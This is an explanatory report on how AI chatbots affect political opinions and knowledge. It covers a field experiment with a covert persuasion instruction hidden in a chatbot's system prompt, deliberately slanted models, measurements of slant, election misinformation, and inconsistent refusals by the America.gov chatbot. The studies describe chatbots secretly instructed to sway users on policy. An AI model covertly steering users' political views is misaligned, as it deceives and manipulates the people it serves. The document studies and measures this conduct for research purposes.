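| Standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no question | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant because the researchers decided in advance to test only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. They detected no effect on the yes-or-no question. The shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale is the same size as the average effect of the 2016 presidential advertisements on candidate ratings.

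The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. In the British experiments on 707 issues, 36% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Similar fading would reduce 0.36 SD to about 0.13, which is still nearly four times the covert effect.

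### Did views drift from week to week?

Repeated exposure might change views gradually, so the researchers included one of the basic income questions in each weekly survey. In the seven surveys during the covert period, the estimated effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None of the estimates was statistically significant, and there was no clear upward trend.

These surveys could easily have missed a small drift. Their standard errors were 0.017 to 0.020 SD, so an effect of 0.034 SD would often have been indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also ran most of the surveys before they found a way to increase exposure. Still, a large shift during those weeks is unlikely, because the interval around even the highest weekly estimate ends at roughly 0.06 SD.

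Answering the same question every week might also have made people stick to their earlier answers. But participants in the open conversation had answered it just as often, and they still moved by 0.36 SD.

### The effect on people the chatbot reached

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never received its argument. This figure is relevant for predicting what would happen if a company changed the instructions for all its users, but it does not show how far the argument moved the people who received it.

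Comparing reached with unreached participants would not answer that question, because people who often discuss jobs and taxes with a chatbot probably differ politically from those who do not. The researchers instead used the random assignment:

1. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points.
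2. Suppose the instruction had no effect on anyone who did not have such a conversation.
3. The average effect of 0.034 SD must then come entirely from those 51 people in every 100. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD.

With unrounded figures, Velez and colleagues get 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136). The true figure could be lower if the assumption in the second step is wrong. The chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking its assigned side. If those mentions also changed some minds, the calculation attributes their effect to the wrong people.

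The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of assignment to the covert chatbot. Rare exposure explains only part of this gap. If the covert chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have doubled to about 0.07 SD, and the open conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive.

A further analysis gave a similar result. The researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many chances to persuade each participant would give the covert chatbot. The third of participants predicted to give the most chances later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but the instruction did not shift their views any more than it shifted the other group's. But the groups differed by only about one conversation per person, so this does not show what many more persuasive conversations would do.

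### Brief remarks and sustained arguments

Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to the subject. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A remark made while helping someone with a budget also leaves little room to present evidence or answer an objection.

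The number of words probably doesn't fully explain why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect. People who encountered its arguments did so in 2.7 conversations on average, so they may have read around 150 words about the policy over the eight weeks. That is about 70% of the amount in the open conversation, but the effect was only a fifth as large. However, the covert chatbot's words were spread across separate conversations, which gave readers time to forget them.

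Some evidence suggests that the effect faded as people forgot the conversations. The effect of assignment was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among everyone with an opening in the previous seven days. But these figures are only suggestive, because people who discuss the economy with a chatbot the day before a survey may differ from others in how easily they change their minds.

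An earlier test suggests that the models weren't bad at covert persuasion. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same service. For a random half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD (0.095 to 0.240), and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. By the end of September the difference was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

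A hidden aim is therefore no great obstacle to persuasion when people spend a conversation on the subject. The two models behind the service also moved views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation, in a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people. These results make the explanation based on brief remarks more plausible, but the eight-week experiment did not test it directly because no group received longer covert arguments about basic income.

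### What users noticed

The covert group was a little more suspicious of its chatbot than the group with the ordinary one. They agreed more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 SD (0.04 to 0.22), and that it felt biased, by 0.12 SD (0.03 to 0.21). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. Their overall trust in the service was no lower, and they did not send significantly fewer messages, although the researchers were paying them to stay active.

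People noticed the open persuasion far more. Those whose chatbot argued openly rated it 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than those who chatted about autumn rated theirs. A company could presumably get a larger effect by having its chatbot argue more forcefully, but it would risk losing users.

The researchers looked for signs of this by generating openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that participants had sent to the covert chatbot. A reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. This is weaker evidence than the participants' own ratings, because no participant saw the openly persuasive replies.

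### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People must receive a message, which means encountering it and paying attention, before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments achieve the first step by paying participants. In the covert experiment, four in ten people never received the message, and most of those who did hardly changed their views.

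A campaign that doesn't control a popular chatbot has to pay to reach people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a video by a human advocate each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained after five weeks. The researchers then worked out the price of reaching people outside a survey and divided it by the expected lasting effect to get the cost of one additional supporter, or "persuaded voter".

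| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for each participant | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paying members of the survey site Prolific to chat | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

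The researchers spent $199.74 advertising the first invitation on Meta, for example, and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. If 5 in every 100 people stay persuaded, each persuaded voter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published version's range as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter.

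The chatbots' lower cost depends on how much of each method's survey effect the researchers assumed would carry over outside the survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this share for a YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. For the chatbots, they assumed that the full effect would carry over. With the median guess, an advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and a persuaded voter would cost about $7. Applying the same 14% to the chatbots would raise their cost per persuaded voter to between roughly $340 and $530. Velez and colleagues' covert effect was about 9% of the open one, so assuming a much smaller effect for chatbots outside a survey seems reasonable, although people who accept an invitation to chat would hear a full argument.

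Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, even if the full survey effect carried over. Prolific had only about 110,000 active members in the United States, enough to persuade about 5,500 voters. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers. That would persuade 21,000 voters under the 1% assumption, but nearly 300,000 under the 14% one.

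In their later comparison, Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025 and found that chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than a campaign advertisement on the same college fees policy. If this advantage lasted, it would reduce the cost per persuaded voter by about a third, but it would not make more people accept an invitation to chat.

### How rarely people bring up politics

A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have to pay for an audience, but it still depends on what users want to discuss. On Velez and colleagues' service, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. About 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, in the two months when those campaigns were under way.

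Figures from a commercial chatbot are similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

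These percentages count conversations rather than people. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign and asks about the election in one of them, that is 0.5% of their conversations, but a survey like Pew's still counts them as a user of election information. The percentages also depend on how politics is defined. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, reports that politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of conversations in Anthropic data from April and May 2026, and that 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation.

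Political use also rises when people vote. The same post estimates that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%, based on a comparison of eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The increase around the general election was much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in late September. In 2024, election-related use of Anthropic's products rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote, according to its *Elections and AI in 2024*.

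An average over an ordinary week therefore understates how often a chatbot could influence voters when they are deciding how to vote. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know little about many of these. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the gap between opposing chatbots was by far the largest in the experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics ballot measure. The basic income experiment ended more than a month before the election, so it did not test a covert chatbot under these conditions.

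### Could a determined company do better?

The experiment tested one policy, a basic income, under conditions that probably made persuasion easier than usual. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas, so party loyalty gives people little reason to resist the argument. Payments and suggested questions also kept participants talking to the chatbot. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

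Other features of the study may have reduced the effect. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt. They did not feed the chatbot biased sources or use post-training for persuasion, a method that made some chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. Participants had used the service for only four weeks beforehand, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

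The makeup of the sample could have biased the results in either direction. About 52% of the participants were registered Democrats and 16% were Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. The participants had also voted more regularly than average, and people who follow politics closely tend to be harder to persuade.

Even a very small effect could decide a close election. If half of all voters used chatbots with a hidden instruction to favour one side, and this moved their votes by 1 percentage point, the overall result would shift by half a point. This calculation is optimistic for the company, since it would need to control nearly every chatbot, and votes for candidates are usually harder to change than opinions on a basic income. The experiment was also too small to show whether the 1-point shift was real, and the true effect could be zero or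 three times as large.

A company could try for a larger effect by having its chatbot raise politics more often or favour one party on many topics, but either would give outsiders more evidence to find. A covert argument has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so auditors can look for it by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers have become more one-sided.

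## Asking about an election when the chatbot is not told to persuade

Few people who ask a chatbot about politics are using one that has been told to change their minds. Most want information or help with a task. In the chat records analysed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. A chatbot can still affect what these people believe through the facts it gets right or wrong, or through slant, the degree to which its answers favour one side in content, emphasis or tone.

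### What British voters learned from chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of 4 July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks. The paper describes what they asked for as information relevant to their electoral choice, but the survey question covered any "UK current affairs or political issues", so someone who asked about a rail strike would count. When asked where they had found out about politics, 9% of people named chatbots, 54% television and 29% internet search.

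The researchers then recruited another 1,147 UK residents for an experiment. Participants rated 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the topics, picked at random, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and then rated all the statements again. The two topics they did not research served as the comparison.

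On the topics they researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The gap between the two widened by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, almost equally for chatbot and search engine users. Chatbot users were also a little faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8.

The words "as effectively as" in the paper's title are a little too strong. In the statistical model's units, research widened the gap by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The interval would have to fit inside that range to show that the two tools are equivalent, but it is more than twice as wide. Chatbot users could have learned anywhere from about a third less to about half more than people who searched.

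American studies have produced similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey tested people's knowledge of crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those without any help and about as much as those who used Google. A chatbot may do better with a reliable source to draw on. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. These voters answered in-depth questions better than voters who used a traditional digital guide, and were less overconfident.

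In another British trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the participant already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is consistent with the large persuasive effects in the other British experiments, because if a chatbot pushes half its users towards a claim and half away from it, average belief in the claim can stay the same even when every user's belief changes.

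Researching a topic changed people's opinions as well as their knowledge. They agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. So a shift to the left after using a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot was slanted.

The chatbots in the study date from 2024. Newer ones can usually search the web, and most search engines now add AI summaries, so chatbots and search engines differ less than they did then. Participants worked on assigned topics in one short session, and the researchers did not test any model known for a strong political bias.

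### Conversations about Biden and Trump

A model can favour one candidate without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics. On average, the models refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. They also wrote longer answers about the benefits of Biden's policies than about those of Trump's. For three of the models, the researchers also tested versions from before post-training, which leaned less towards Biden.

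They then asked 935 registered American voters to divide 100 points between the two candidates. Of these, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The models were told to discuss the candidates' policies but were not told to persuade anyone. The other 240 voters wrote their own thoughts on political questions.

Average support for Biden among the chatbot users rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among neutral participants, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Compared with the people who only wrote, support rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. These effects are at least as large as that of each chatbot in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, where the chatbots were told to persuade.

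The paper's best-known figure is larger, with Biden's lead among the chatbot users growing from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the researchers counted anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. The figure also leaves out the comparison group.

The models' slant may not have caused the shift. Llama 3 leaned most towards Biden and had the smallest estimated effect, while GPT-4 leaned least and had the largest, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Among neutral participants, however, more pro-Biden answers were associated with larger shifts. Reading about the candidates through a search engine might also have moved people's views, as it did in Britain, but nobody in the experiment did this. The researchers also seem to have recruited the comparison group separately, so it may have differed from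 the other groups in unmeasured ways.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) provides better evidence that people follow a model's own position. In its randomised experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model.

### Models that researchers slanted on purpose

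Researchers can also isolate the effect of slant by adding it deliberately. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers created the partisan versions by adding hidden text to each message, and the resulting slant was strong. On a political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

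In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Even so, Democrats supported conservative causes more after using the conservative version of the model than after using the neutral one, and Republicans supported them less after using the liberal version. On causes that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no additional effect, because the neutral version had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

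In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and the model commented on their plans. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's share by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

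About 54% of the people who used a partisan version of the chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias made them less likely to be swayed. The sample was small, though, and people who notice bias may differ from others in other ways. The researchers measured opinions only right after the conversations.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that slant can change opinions and decisions. It shows what an operator could achieve with a few lines of hidden text, but it is limited evidence about a chatbot with its ordinary settings, whose slant is usually weaker.

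### Measuring slant with pairs of prompts

AI companies say they try to keep default slant small, and some publish measurements. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that works as follows:

1. The testers write two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy.
2. The model answers each request separately.
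3. Another AI model compares the answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores badly for even-handedness.

The grader also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. In a November 2025 test of 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

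By October, Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that no number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error could be found for that result. In the website's own test, two of the models gave even-handed answers to between 34 and 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to check a score of 99%, because even a perfect result would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

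Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading in 2025, so it may have favoured its own company's models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude was sometimes the stricter grader, marking down pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearer or more persuasive.

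A high score doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate, because two answers can be equally detailed and both wrong. The 2025 test used only single replies, mostly on American topics, and gave every topic the same weight. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in other languages and found that a model's neutrality depends on the language of the prompt. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that models look moderate on average because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out.

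Most importantly, many of the prompts ask the model to argue for a side. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still answer that it is wrong whenever someone asks whether it is right.

### A test with direct questions

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked direct questions of this kind for the Washington Post. In the test, published in June, six models answered each question in no more than 30 words, without personalisation. A reporter then sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model:

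| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so Claude and Grok differ by one answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss as a difference of one answer. Schaul also asked each model every question five times, and the balance of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

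Claude can score about 95% on Anthropic's test and give one-sided answers to 43% of the Post's questions because the tests measure different things. The word limit also matters, since a model with 30 words may have to choose between explaining one argument and listing two. Anthropic told the Post that Claude normally has more room for context. Anthropic's 2025 test also included the instructions that Claude gets in its consumer app, some of which concern political balance, whereas the Post used its own. Such instructions can affect the answers. Harrison (2025) reports that in the Stanford research behind the Post's questions, a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the Post's findings.

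Giving both sides is not always better. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Neither test measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

### Factual errors before the 2026 midterms

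A politically neutral answer can still give the wrong date for an election. Several tests in 2026 found many such errors, but the error rates are not comparable because the questions differed. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, a broader category than false.

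The rate was lower in October, when the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. Dewey Square found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

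Also in October, the Washington Post published *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a test of more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had written for addresses in every US county. In the test, 48% of the guides did not name the voter's congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, or about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT was among the chatbots with the fewest wrong districts, but only because it usually named none. It also listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Because the test covered every county, sparsely populated counties count for much more in these percentages than their share of voters.

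Some errors came from websites that were themselves largely AI-generated. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing one such site, whose owner called it "a small beta site" and has since corrected it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now includes voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Better sources should help, but as of October the Post still found significant errors in both companies' chatbots. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them, so the Post's figures may be out of date.

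Users may not notice such mistakes. In the British survey, 87% of the people who had used chatbots for political information considered it accurate. But the American tests counted errors in answers to journalists and researchers without following any voters, so they cannot show how many people received a wrong answer, checked it elsewhere, missed a deadline or voted differently because of it.

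## Why the same question got different answers on America.gov

The tests before the midterms looked for wrong answers, but a chatbot can also answer one person correctly and refuse to answer the next. The US government's chatbot did this in late September 2026 when people asked who won the 2020 presidential election.

### Two days of answers and refusals

President Trump launched America.gov on Tuesday 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the site will eventually let people apply for federal services, but for now it only answers questions, using about 29,000 government websites. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs the site, which uses two commercial language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

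At first the chatbot answered that Joe Biden had won in 2020, citing the National Archives' count of 306 electoral votes to 232, according to *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026). This contradicted Trump, who has long claimed to have won. The responses began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

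The chatbot was inconsistent about which questions it refused. It answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it that afternoon, and was answering similar questions again by the evening (Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). At about 9:15 am on Wednesday, an Axios reporter asked who had won the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. By the time the reporter's article came out that afternoon, the chatbot was answering the reporter too (Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*).

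The chatbot refused only some of the questions that were awkward for Trump. On Wednesday it declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election, which it had discussed the day before. But it still said that official figures did not support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation ever" under Biden, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

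### Five possible causes

Lotz and the experts in the article raise five possible explanations:

- Chance. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggests that a factual question with political overtones may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political. It may then answer on some occasions and refuse on others.
- Changed instructions. Someone may have edited the system prompt or another safeguard. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation thinks chance could be responsible, but that the safeguards could also be steering the output towards what the president or his party wants.
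- Two models. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently.
- Stored answers. America.gov says it may keep some answers for up to two hours and reuse them.
- Wording. In Jacksonville, Florida, "Who won the 2020 election?" and a question about what federal sources say on the matter got different responses.

The evidence does not show which of these caused the different answers. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's safeguards, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. Fortune's headline on Weissert's story blames the White House for the refusals, and Legum calls them censorship, but neither article shows that anyone changed a setting. AFP described this as unclear.

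The timing of the refusals on Tuesday is some evidence that the operators changed something. Refusals on several subjects came soon after a series of answers, which is hard to explain by chance alone because chance refusals should be scattered through the day. But a single change on Tuesday would not explain why people in different places got opposite responses on Wednesday morning, or why the answers came back. The operators would have had to switch a restriction on and off, or apply it to only some requests.

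Stored answers could make chance look like a deliberate change. If the chatbot happens to refuse one person and the site stores that refusal, others who ask the same question may get the same refusal for the next two hours. Causes can also combine. With a new instruction to avoid political commentary, a question that the model had always answered might become borderline, and the model would then answer or refuse it by chance.

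### How a model chooses its words

Chance affects a chatbot's answers through sampling, the random draw of each next piece of text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain where the probabilities for the draw come from. The model gives every possible next piece a score, *z*, which is higher the better the piece fits the text so far. The software then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of piece *i* is

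*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and the bottom of the fraction adds up the results for all possible pieces. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores.

Suppose there are only two options, with scores of 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the favourite has a probability of 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.73. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between them and raises the probability to 0.88. Dividing them by 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 0.62. The table also gives the results for a favourite with a lead of 3.

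| Temperature | Favourite's probability, lead of 1 | Favourite's probability, lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

A single draw can decide the whole response, because each later piece has to fit those already chosen. One America.gov answer began "Joseph R. Biden Jr. won", while refusals began with phrases such as "I do not provide". If the score for "Joseph" were 1 higher than the score for "I" at a temperature of 1, about 27 people in 100 would get a refusal. If a new instruction raised the score for "I" by 2, about 73 in 100 would get one. The chatbot would give mixed responses with or without the new instruction, so a mixture alone does not show whether the instructions have changed.

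Real responses are more complicated than this example. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. The software samples that reasoning in the same way, so the draw that decides the answer may happen there. The public also does not know what temperature America.gov uses.

The draws use random-looking numbers that a program produces from a starting value called a seed. The same seed gives the same numbers, so the draws are not strictly random. A sampled answer would repeat exactly if the seed, model, text, settings and computing conditions were the same. Hydari and Iqbal note that some companies let programmers set a seed but promise only their best effort at repeating the answer, because the computing conditions can change.

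### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually picks the piece with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the answers can still differ.

One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of calculations for each piece of text.

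Companies process requests from many users in groups to make better use of their hardware, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. Hydari and Iqbal describe work by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that this is often the main cause of the variation. The same group of requests can give the same result every time, but a user's question is processed in different groups at different times, so the answer can depend slightly on who else is using the service.

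In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had four small, openly available models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek answer each exam question 50 times, grouped with 1 to 15 other questions. They then compared the probabilities of possible next pieces of text across the runs, stopping where any run's wording diverged from the others.

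For most possible pieces, the probability hardly changed between runs. For roughly 1% of them, the highest and lowest values were about 5 percentage points apart. The large changes occurred when a piece's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9, and they tended to be larger in bigger groups.

Under the temperature formula, rounding changes probabilities near 50% more than those near 0% or 100%. Suppose rounding raises one option's score by 0.05 relative to the other's. If the two were tied, that option's probability rises from 50% to 51.25%, but if it was already at 99%, its probability rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. At temperature zero, rounding can change the choice only when the top two scores are almost equal. But a long answer contains many choices, and once one piece differs, the text after it can differ too.

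Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single processor and did not ask about politics. They expect that spreading a model over several processors, as companies do with large models, could add variation. Still, rounding alone seems unlikely to explain the America.gov refusals. It could produce a mixture of answers and refusals only if their scores were almost exactly tied, whereas ordinary sampling can produce that mixture when the scores are further apart.

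### How many times to ask

Suppose a chatbot answers a question 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. If someone asks it twice, the chance that it answers once and refuses once is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, since either can come first. If someone asks it ten times, the chance that it answers all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that all ten responses match is almost the same, because ten refusals in a row are extremely unlikely.

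| Probability of the more common response | Two askings disagree | Ten askings all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% |

A reporter who asks this chatbot the same question twice will usually conclude that it is consistent. A few will get an answer in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon, and may conclude that somebody has censored it. If 20 reporters each ask once in the morning and once in the afternoon, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets an answer and then a refusal. Reporters who get two answers have less to report, so news stories are likely to exaggerate how often responses change.

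Asking more often gives a better estimate of the probability. If the true probability is *p* and someone asks *n* times, the standard error of the observed share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed share and the true probability. If the true probability is 0.9, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points when a researcher asks the question 10 times, 3 points at 100 times, and just under 1 point at 1,000 times. To halve the error, the researcher has to ask the question four times as many times.

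When all the responses are the same, the formula gives a misleading error of zero because the observed share is 100%. A chatbot that refuses 26% of the time would still answer ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten answers without a refusal do not prove that it never refuses. To rule out a refusal rate of 1% with similar confidence, a researcher would need about 300 answers without a refusal.

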